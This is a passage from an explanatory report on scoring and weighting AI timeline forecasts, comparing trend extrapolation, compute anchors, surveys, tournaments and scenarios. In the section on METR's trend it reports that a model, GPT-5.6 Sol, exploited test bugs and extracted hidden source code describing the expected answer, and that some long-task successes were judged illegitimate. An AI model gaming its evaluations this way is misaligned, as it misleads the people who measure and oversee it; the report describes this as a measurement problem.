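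titotal showed how little the data help with this choice. Two curves with three parameters each fitted METR's measurements almost equally well, yet by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. A set of six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to ten years away to never. Lifland and Kokotajlo accept this. A scorer should conclude that fit to the existing series can't separate these rules, and that only measurements taken after each forecaster has committed to a curve will do so.

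titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research in 2022 went at about 0.6 times the speed it would have had with no AI help, which makes no sense. Lifland and Kokotajlo traced this to a bug. Their code interpolated between a present speed of 1.1 and a future speed of 8.5 by taking the geometric mean of the whole numbers, which gives 3.06 halfway. They had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives 1.87. With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve matched the past well. They call the good match largely luck, because they had not run the model backwards before publishing.

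An accidental fit is in one way better evidence than a deliberate one, because nobody adjusted the model to get it. But the modelers found this fit while repairing a model that a critic had just shown to be wrong, and outsiders must rely on their account of what the code was meant to do. The next version's fit is no longer accidental. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain that they chose a shrinkage of 8% per doubling partly because much stronger shrinkage matches the past poorly, so the past can't also test that choice. They add that matching the past should not be the only consideration, since METR's series is noisy and joins three different benchmarks.

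The team's publicity raised another problem for scoring. The AI 2027 website showed a curve of future time horizons, and members of the team later pointed out that new METR results fell close to it. titotal found that the curve had not come from the model. Lifland and Kokotajlo agree that they should have used or labelled it differently. They argue that the mistake understated their case, because the model's central path was lower in 2025, so the new results would have looked like stronger support for fast progress. The same results give the published graph and the model different error scores, so an evaluator has to choose which one to score before seeing the results.

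titotal's broader complaint is that the model has too many moving parts for so few data: nine parameters in the simpler version by titotal's count, against 11 measurements. The forecasters set many of these by judgement instead of fitting them, so the formula for overfitting does not apply directly. But they had seen the data, and Lifland has conceded that he probably tuned some inputs towards his existing beliefs without meaning to. In that case a good score would mostly be evidence of the forecasters' judgement, which the model only put into numbers.

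Lifland and Kokotajlo reply that leaving factors out of the model would not remove the judgement, since the forecaster would still have to adjust for them privately. They also say that a model combined with intuition beats intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models*, a third-party response, likewise accepts the technical faults but finds titotal too sure of the philosophical conclusions.

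A scorer could test the claim about intuition by recording what a forecaster believes before using the model, what the model gives, and what the forecaster believes afterwards. Part of this record exists for Lifland. With his inputs, the forecast's two models gave medians of August 2027 and December 2028, while his overall median was 2030. He moved it later because he expected unmodelled factors to cause delays. Each date can get its own score, although all three concern a single event.

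### Which version owns the record

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that fixing the faults found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and making a few small improvements of their own moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. If one arrives by then, the original version's log score will be 0.60 and the corrected version's 1.20, where lower is better. If none does, the scores will be 0.80 and 0.36. The AI Futures Project's forecasters have since moved their dates earlier again and expect even more capable systems in 2027, so the version with the bugs may still score better.

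Other methods change just as much. Lifland and Kokotajlo write that Davidson's later compute-based model of AI progress used some badly wrong inputs, and that correcting them moves its median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

When a forecasting method has been revised, a scorer could assign the track record to the first version, which made its forecast before anyone knew the outcome. However, its developers have abandoned that version. Scoring the current version means relying on a hindcast made by people who already know where the old version failed. Only the team stays the same through all the revisions, and weighting by the team's record would mean rating the people rather than the method. Climate scientists avoid most of this difficulty because they can run each new version of a model over the whole historical period and compare it with the same observations as every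 other model.

Even the dates of revisions can be hard to establish. thezvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, writes that Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 because of events after publication. Lifland and Kokotajlo say it was already 2028 on the day they published. Anyone scoring his forecast would need to know which account is right, and only a dated archive could settle it. The forecasters did record one revision, in a note in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which says that one 90th percentile was raised from 2050 to beyond 2050 four days after publication.

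### The method or the person using it

The same forecast allows a clean comparison of people using one method. Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and a team from the forecasting company FutureSearch all estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive, using the same definition and models. Their overall medians were 2030, 2028 and 2033 respectively, as Schwarz sets out for FutureSearch in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*. The 90th percentile was 2040 for Jurkovic and beyond 2050 for the other two.

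One input shows how such gaps arise. For the simpler model, Jurkovic assumed that a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of about a month and a half, and Lifland assumed ten years. Ten years is 80 times as long, or 6.3 more doublings, which moves the date by 3.7 years if the horizon doubles every seven months. METR's data don't contribute to the gap, because both forecasters start from the same curve. If a superhuman coder arrived in 2028, that would favour Jurkovic's threshold over Lifland's, but it wouldn't clearly show whether trend extrapolation itself works.

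People who agree on the measurements can still disagree widely about what they mean. Lifland takes long horizons on coding tasks as a sign that AI will soon take over a company's programming and then its research. On Epoch AI's podcast, Ege Erdil, who worked there at the time, inferred much less about general capability from the same benchmarks. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median at the time as roughly 2055 to 2060 for the year when the United States economy grows by more than 5%. Some of the gap of 25 years or more between their forecasts exists because they predict different events, and an economy could take years to respond to a superhuman coder. The rest comes from disagreement about how far success on tests carries over to ordinary work, which can't be settled by fitting a curve to the test scores.

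Separating a method's effect on accuracy from its user's would take a crossed design, in which several people each use several methods on the same questions. Weighting methods makes sense if scores differ mainly between methods, but if they differ mainly between people, the weights should go to people instead. The 2025 forecast partly follows this design. Lifland's two models gave medians 16 months apart, while the three forecasters' overall medians spanned five years, so the forecaster mattered more than the model. But that is one event, still unresolved when they made their forecasts, and the overall medians include adjustments each forecaster made outside the models.

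A scorer can also remove the effect of the user's judgment by fixing a rule in advance, for example "continue the doubling rate of the past two years and assume that a horizon of one working month is enough". Anyone who applies that rule gets the same date, so the score measures only the rule. However, few forecasters use a rule that rigid, and its record would be weak evidence of how accurate their published, adjusted forecasts are.

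### Methods that share data

The climate formula would reduce the weight of AI methods that resemble one another. Suppose three of five methods rely on METR's time horizons so heavily that the formula treats them as exact copies. It divides each copy's weight by three, and after rescaling the copies get 0.11 each and the other two methods get 0.33 each. The copies' combined weight falls from 60% under equal weights to 33%. However, the formula identifies copies by their output. Jurkovic and Lifland worked from the same measurements, but their thresholds were 80 times apart, so their forecasts could look independent. A survey and a compute anchor that happened to give the same median would look like copies. For AI, a scorer would do better to list the data and assumptions behind each method, as Boé did with the components of climate models.

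The table sets the five methods against what the climate scheme needs.

| Method | Quantity it shares with other methods | Can a scorer run it on the past? | Does it stay the same over time? | Would two users get the same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Benchmark scores and time horizons; a date for AGI needs a threshold | Yes, though often on data that researchers assembled later | The rule can, but forecasters often change the curve and its slope | Only if the rule fixes the curve and the threshold |
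| Compute anchor | A year for transformative AI; the size of training runs on the way | Only the trends in price, spending and algorithms | No, forecasters often revise the inputs | No, it depends on which anchors they favour |
| Expert survey | Whatever the organisers asked, usually years for broad milestones | No | Questions may stay the same while the respondents change | Nearly, apart from how analysts fit and merge the answers |
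| Platform or market | The probability of one precisely worded event | No | The forecast moves constantly, so the scorer must fix a date | There is no single user; the answer depends on who takes part |
| Scenario | Dated events, mostly without probabilities | No | No, each scenario is a new piece of writing | No |

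## How accurate have surveys, tournaments and prediction markets been on AI?

Nobody can rerun a survey or a market on past events, so the track record of these methods consists of forecasts that have already resolved. Few such forecasts about AI exist, and many concern the same handful of benchmarks.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 on threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to Hadshar (2023), *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, it had 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts. They worked in teams through four stages, wrote down their reasons, and could win prizes for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

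The tournament had 172 questions, and 38 had resolved by mid-2025. Four of those concerned AI tests. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a set of exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The fourth question was about an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a level that AI systems reached in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

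| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. If the two groups start with equal weight, multiplying the four ratios together under Bayes' rule gives odds of about 65 to 1 for the experts, or 98% of the weight. This treats the four questions as independent, but all of them depended on how fast AI models improved after 2022, so a single surprise could account for all four. If they count as one question with a typical ratio of 2.8, the experts get 74%. Neither weight would have produced a good forecast, because a linear pool of two forecasts always lies between them, which for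 the olympiad means between 2.3% and 8.6%.

The experts' lead may also depend on very few people's forecasts. Hadshar reports that five AI specialists forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists, and nine forecast the date of "advanced AI", compared with about 30 superforecasters on each question. If as few specialists forecast the benchmarks, one or two could have changed the expert figure a lot. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the experts, according to the Astral Codex Ten post *The Extinction Tournament*. But he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants, and he was more worried about AI than most superforecasters.

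The same post quotes the institute's first report on the tournament, which found little or no difference between the groups' forecasts of MATH, MMLU and QuALITY scores for 2030. Two groups can agree on a central estimate but disagree about how likely a much higher score is, and that disagreement shows only when the result lands in the upper tail, as it did here.

Superforecasters also seem to have underestimated spending. Their median forecast for the cost of the largest AI training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but a 2023 leak put the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $63 million, though that figure may be imprecise. Errors in spending forecasts carry over into compute-based forecasts that use them. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* matches the tournament's spending question to an input of one of Epoch AI's models. Hadshar describes a similar exercise that put some of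 the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's compute-anchor model, which gave a median date for transformative AI of about 2080, compared with Cotra's own median of 2040.

Experts were too optimistic about climate technology, and more so than superforecasters. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual total was 0.01 million. Experts had forecast faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Their better AI scores may therefore come from general optimism about technology rather than special insight into AI.

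Over all 38 questions the groups scored almost the same. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Weighting by accuracy on every question would therefore treat the groups equally, even though the experts did better on the AI questions. Climate modellers who follow Parker would score only the questions relevant to the forecast they need, but here that leaves only four closely related outcomes.

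Expertise and forecasting skill helped, as educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. But individual participants did not beat two rules that require neither, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The AI benchmarks fit neither description, so the result is weak evidence about how well trend extrapolation predicts AI progress.

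Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 84th. The medians probably beat the no-change rule, although the evidence is weak, and they did not beat trend extrapolation. The gain from pooling was more than five times the largest gap between groups, so on this record, pooling many people's forecasts helps much more than choosing the right group.

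### Short-range scores and long-range views

The institute also compared participants' scores on the 38 near-term questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, to see whether short-range accuracy would identify the people to trust about the distant future. All the correlations were close to zero. If the same holds for forecasts of when AGI will arrive, weighting participants by their short-range accuracy would produce about the same combined forecast as weighting them equally.

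Noisy scores can also produce a correlation near zero. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the share of variation in scores that comes from skill. If skill accounts for a quarter of the variation and luck for the rest, a true correlation of 0.4 appears as 0.2. With only 38 questions, the true correlation could still be modest, though it is probably not strong.

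Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. People who disagreed greatly about 2100 could therefore make similar forecasts for 2024, so outcomes in 2024 could do little to show whose forecasts were more accurate.

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, describes a later project that tested this. It involved 22 people chosen for their opposing views, who spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring the two groups closer together, but the best one would have closed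 only about one percentage point of the gap on average. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, so forecasters who agree on AI's arrival can still disagree widely about its consequences.

Because nobody can yet score forecasts for 2100, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting other participants' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the people who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. Weighting participants by these scores would lower the combined risk estimate, while weighting them by their accuracy on resolved questions would hardly change it. But reciprocal scoring only measures how well people predict the others' forecasts, and on AI benchmarks those forecasts were too low.

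A group's long-range forecast can also be hard to identify. Hadshar reports that superforecasters in the tournament gave about a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. In a survey afterwards, they gave 13% to AGI by 2070, defined as AI that can cheaply substitute for all human labour or that changes the world as profoundly. They also gave 3.8% to a year of more than 15% world economic growth by 2070, but only 3% to such a year by 2100, although the later date includes the earlier one. Anyone weighting the superforecasters' forecasts would first have to choose between these answers.

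### A survey of forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website with a newsletter on AI, asked people to forecast AI progress over the year. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents found the survey through the newsletter or AI Digest's posts on X. Of the respondents, 73% had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

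Half of the survey covered benchmarks related to AI research. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 1 matches human experts. SWE-bench Verified tests the ability to fix real software, Cybench uses tasks from hacking competitions, OSWorld tests simple computer use, and FrontierMath consists of very hard math problems. In the last column of the table, 1 means the median forecast got the size of the year's rise exactly right.

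| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast rise divided by actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
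| Americans naming computers or technology as the top US problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 6.6 |

These forecasts were much better than the benchmark forecasts of 2022. The median forecast beat an assumption of no change on all five benchmarks and on revenue, but did worse on public concern. The 2025 respondents were different people, drawn from a group that already expected fast progress, and they had to forecast only one year ahead, so the improvement does not show that forecasters in general have learned.

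The near-perfect FrontierMath result came partly from errors that cancelled out. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median of forecasts made before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual outcome, while the median of those made afterward was around 10% too high. The outcomes also have weaknesses. The 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, while Epoch AI's tests, which were used to resolve the question, gave o3 at most 18.7%. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven problems, and Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

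Epoch AI gives two likely reasons for the miss on Cybench. Some respondents judged the tasks hard without extrapolating the existing scores. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

The revenue error had simpler causes. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents who explained their forecasts also assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct start. Revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

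Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. About 77% of all the intervals for the seven questions in the table contained the outcome, including 87% on SWE-bench Verified but only 58% on revenue. The average looks well calibrated, but all the respondents faced the same seven outcomes, so the figure could have been very different in another year.

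The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The score rests on only three questions, and OpenAI itself decided the outcomes. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework during the year.

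Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected them later. The later group did slightly better, with a mean accuracy score of 0.059 against −0.014, on a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally skilled, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time. The first group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. People can also agree about future benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean, as Lifland and Erdil did.

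Cotra, who built the compute anchors, finished third. That result adds to her track record as a forecaster but is only weak evidence that her anchors are accurate, because they forecast the date of transformative AI rather than next year's benchmark scores.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry staff and superforecasters every month, along with members of the public. Most of the panel's questions resolve in 2030 or later. Two questions about the end of 2026 can already be partly answered, because the final result can't be lower than the best score so far.

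One survey question was about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. Late in 2025, the median expert expected the best score on its hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

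A reader commented on the institute's post that the test had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 20% would solve five or more of 15 problems about one time in six. The question also counts the best score of any model, and the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate true ability. Forecasters could have allowed for both effects, so their forecast was still too low, but the result is weaker evidence of a jump in ability than it looks from the percentages.

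The other question is what the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tests will be by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Eighteen days after the survey opened, Mythos was measured at just over three hours, so the public's median was already too low.

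The experts' figure amounts to about 1.2 doublings in eight months, or one every seven months, which is the rate METR first reported. But the same experts' median year for AI reaching eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes another 1.2 doublings, and spreading those over about three and a half years means nearly three years per doubling. The superforecasters' median for eight hours was 2028, about a year and a half after the end of 2026, which implies a doubling roughly every 15 months. Some experts may expect progress to slow, or may have answered the two questions without checking one against the other. If the horizon reaches eight hours in 2027, the panel will have a good record on one of these questions and a poor one on the other, although both concern the same trend.

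### The AI Impacts surveys

Researchers who answer the AI Impacts surveys mostly give dates for distant milestones, so few of their answers have resolved. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), respondents to the mid-2022 survey expected it to be years before AI could write a high-school history essay or answer easily searchable questions better than an expert. ChatGPT came out months later and could do both at least passably by the end of 2022.

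These answers are hard to score because, unlike a tournament question, the history essay milestone has no rule for deciding when a machine has met it. Someone who sets a low bar for the essay would date the milestone to 2022 and find a large forecast error. Someone who also requires reliable facts would date it later and find a smaller error.

Changes in the medians provide more evidence. A forecast date should move later as time passes without the event, because the earliest possibilities are ruled out. But between the 2022 round and the one in December 2024, the median year for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved 17 years earlier. If respondents had used all the information they had, later rounds would have been about as likely to move the date earlier as later. However, the shift may reflect one surprise, the arrival of capable chatbots, and the people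 who answered changed from round to round. The revision also shows only that researchers came to think their earlier answers were wrong, and the new answers could be wrong too.

Agreement between surveys did not make them accurate. Hadshar lists three surveys from before 2020 with medians of 2060, 2061 and 2068 for roughly the same milestone. The surveys had different organisers, but all of the organisers asked AI researchers, who had read much the same literature and seen the same slow progress.

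The wording of a question can also change the answer more than any difference between respondents does. In a survey of the public connected with the 2022 tournament, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. AI researchers are presumably less sensitive to this, but how much less is unknown.

### Metaculus and money markets

The best published comparison of a forecasting platform with other forecasters on AI comes from contests that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran from 2021 to 2023. Forecasters predicted scores on benchmarks including MATH and MMLU. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that progress on such benchmarks fell far into the upper tail of AI experts' and superforecasters' forecasts. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated,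 meaning that their stated probabilities came closest to how often the events happened. Superforecasters recruited through Hypermind, a forecasting company, underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters were still underestimating progress.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* ranks the forecasters in the same contests differently, with experts underestimating progress even more than the others did. The two accounts may be describing different groups of experts or different years. Either way, the contests cover a handful of outcomes, and Steinhardt was scoring forecasts that included his own. The 2022 tournament also included MATH and MMLU again, so the superforecasters' misses on those benchmarks are partly the same miss counted twice, although the superforecasters may not have been the same people each time.

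Metaculus also has two questions on when general AI will arrive, one with a lower bar, often called "weak AGI", and one with a higher bar. Hadshar notes that their median dates at the end of October 2022 were 2028 and 2040. Metaculus' own question list for July 2026 shows August 2028 and October 2032. The date for the lower bar has barely changed in nearly four years, while the date for the higher bar is now about eight years earlier.

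Neither date can be scored yet, and a forecast with a median of 2028 would not be a failure if nothing had happened by 2026. The first date has stayed stable, which at least shows that the crowd has not been repeatedly surprised in one direction. The tournament's superforecasters answered a question of difficulty between the two, and on the same day in 2022 they gave 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. If a system passes that test before 2035, the outcome will fall outside their interval, and the Metaculus crowd will have been closer on the question where the two groups differed most.

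Less has been published about the accuracy of real-money markets on AI than about that of Metaculus. None of the comparisons described here included a real-money market, so their accuracy on AI has to be inferred from other subjects or from theory. In theory, there is some reason to expect accurate prices on short-term questions, because traders lose money when they are wrong, but less reason on long-term ones. If a trader can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a contract that pays one dollar in ten years is worth about 68 cents today even when the event is certain, unless the exchange pays interest on the money it holds. The price of a contract on AGI by 2036 would then understate the probability by about a third, and anyone comparing the market with a survey would have to correct for this first.

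*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. The organisers would track the calibration of machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets separately, and use the results to weight each group's longer-range forecasts.

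## How accurate have trend extrapolation, compute anchors and scenarios been?

Surveys, tournaments and markets produce probabilities that people can score when a question resolves. Trend extrapolation, compute anchors and scenarios mostly produce a curve, a set of inputs or a story, and few people have applied a proper scoring rule to them. Evaluators have instead compared each forecast with later measurements, such as the length of task AI can finish or how fast algorithms improved.

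### METR's trend, a year later

In March 2025, METR reported that AI time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months, or about 213 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes in METR's January 2026 table. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 346 days later, on 5 February 2026. Extrapolating the trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 2^(346/213), or about 3.1 hours, but METR measured about 12 hours.

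The table repeats the calculation with other growth rates.

| Rule, starting from 60 minutes | Horizon on 5 February 2026 | Measured value divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months (METR, March 2025) | 3.1 hours | 3.9 |
| First doubling in 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter (the accelerating curve in AI 2027's model) | 6.8 hours | 1.8 |
| Doubling every 129 days (METR's 2026 fit to models since 2023) | 6.4 hours | 1.9 |
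| Doubling every 89 days (METR's January 2026 fit to models since 2024) | 14.8 hours | 0.8 |

METR and the AI 2027 team published the first two rules in March and April 2025, within weeks of the starting date. The other two are hindcasts, because METR fitted them partly to models released during that year. Even so, the 129-day rate forecasts well below 12 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days for that rate, which puts the forecast between 4.6 and 10 hours.

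Some of the miss comes from a change in the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons. In January 2026 METR replaced its task suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1, and METR (2026) says that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks are included. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), METR first gave GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On the new suite it got 3 hours 34 minutes. The seven-month rule gives about 1 hour 42 minutes for that date, which was too low by a factor of about 1.3 on the old suite and 2.1 on the new one. METR did not re-estimate any model from before 2023, so it cannot compare growth on the two suites over the whole period.

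The Opus 4.6 estimate is also uncertain. METR first published about 14.5 hours, then lowered it to 12.0 in March after finding a mistake in its curve-fitting. For Opus 4.5, the previous model, the upper end of the confidence interval was 2.3 times the central estimate even on the new suite. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the other times. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on these long tasks to be illegitimate. Even if the true horizon were half the published one, it would be almost double the forecast, so the seven-month rule was probably too slow, but nobody knows by exactly how much.

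Later measurements are harder to use. METR's chart gives "at least 16 hours" for Anthropic's Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, when the seven-month rule implied about four, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that task suite. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated on the same set-up. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts. Lee (2026) had already suggested in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the chart might soon be obsolete. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks, and Newsroom America reports that growth on tasks with automatically checkable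 answers is still exponential.

A forecaster who used the trend to predict useful work would have made a different error. Naam puts the length of research task that AI completes 80% of the time at about nine minutes inside Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He expected some gap because METR measures tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster.

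Naam also finds that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Growth appears faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, then, success was about 11 percentage points lower when tasks were twice as long. If the next doubling lowers it by the same amount, agents succeeded on about 24% of tasks of eight to 16 hours, roughly their March rate on tasks a quarter as long. The task length at which they succeed about a quarter of the time would then have doubled twice in seven months, close to METR's recent pace. Success also varied greatly by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that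 serves models to users, so a change in the mix of tasks could move the overall figure.

The seven-month trend was therefore too slow as a forecast of METR's own benchmark but too fast as a forecast of reliable work inside companies. Anyone scoring the trend has to decide which of these it was meant to predict.

### The compute anchors, input by input

Cotra's 2020 forecast depends on the computation required for transformative AI and on trends in spending, hardware prices and algorithms. Those three trends determine growth in effective compute, which is the computation developers can afford multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency.

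Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares these inputs with actual outcomes, using John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's later model. Crox took the outcomes from Epoch AI's data. The table's forecast for physical compute is the total forecast divided by the algorithmic part.

| Growth per year | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest training runs | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
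| Efficiency of algorithms | about 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra and Davidson were both close on spending and hardware prices. They left out a smaller factor, the growing length of training runs, and greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. Measured growth in effective compute was about three times the forecast, with algorithms accounting for a factor of 2.3 and physical compute for 1.3.

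The algorithm figure came mainly from one paper, which compared six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. The computation needed to match the 2012 model halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew by a factor of 1.7 a year. Cotra reasoned that progress on a narrow task with a clear benchmark would be faster than progress towards transformative AI, so she assumed a lower factor of 1.3. The measured factor was 3.0. She wrote at the time that she had spent less effort on the algorithm figure than on any other input and that many readers would want to change it.

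Using the paper's rate without adjustment would have helped only a little, because projected effective compute would have grown about 4.7 times a year, still less than half the measured rate. Later research found that apparent algorithmic progress varies by a factor of ten with the difficulty of the task, and that paper used an easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements.

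Small differences in yearly growth matter because they compound. Astral Codex Ten estimates that AGI needs about twelve factors of ten more compute than 2020's training runs used. If compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, reaching that level takes 21.6 years, and if it grows by a factor of 10.7, it takes 11.7 years, so this simplified calculation moves the date from 2042 to 2032. If the estimate of the compute required were off by a factor of ten, the date would move by only 1.8 years at the slower rate. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's median went from 2043 to 2030.

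The evidence that the method was sound apart from one wrong input is weaker than it looks. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tests the corrected model by comparing its forecast of 2030 with what informed people now expect. The two match, but nobody knows yet whether those people are right. Alexander also helped to write AI 2027, so he has a view of his own about that date.

The method itself caused part of the failure. It requires a rate of algorithmic progress on a task that no one has yet performed, so forecasters have to estimate it from other tasks, whose rates differ widely. Cotra also entered the main growth rates as single values. About two years later, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that this made the model overconfident. Using a range for each rate would have put more probability on early dates. The published model gave less than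 10% to dates as early as today's typical median. The blogger Nostalgebraist had pointed out that an elaborate model could depend on one or two guesses, but mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside.

Compute anchors' estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI have hardly been tested. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train in 2020, and at the measured growth rate the largest runs passed 10^24, the low end of Cotra's lifetime anchor, within two years. Transformative AI did not follow, which rules out the lowest estimates but leaves the rest of the range open. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the human-brain anchor, with a planning horizon of hours to days, barely changes the model's dates. Criticism of the stranger anchors, such as the computation performed by all animals over evolutionary history, therefore has little bearing on the model's forecasts.

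### AI 2027, graded by its authors

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each quantitative prediction a pace, where 1 means events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. The table shows the main results.

| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
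| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
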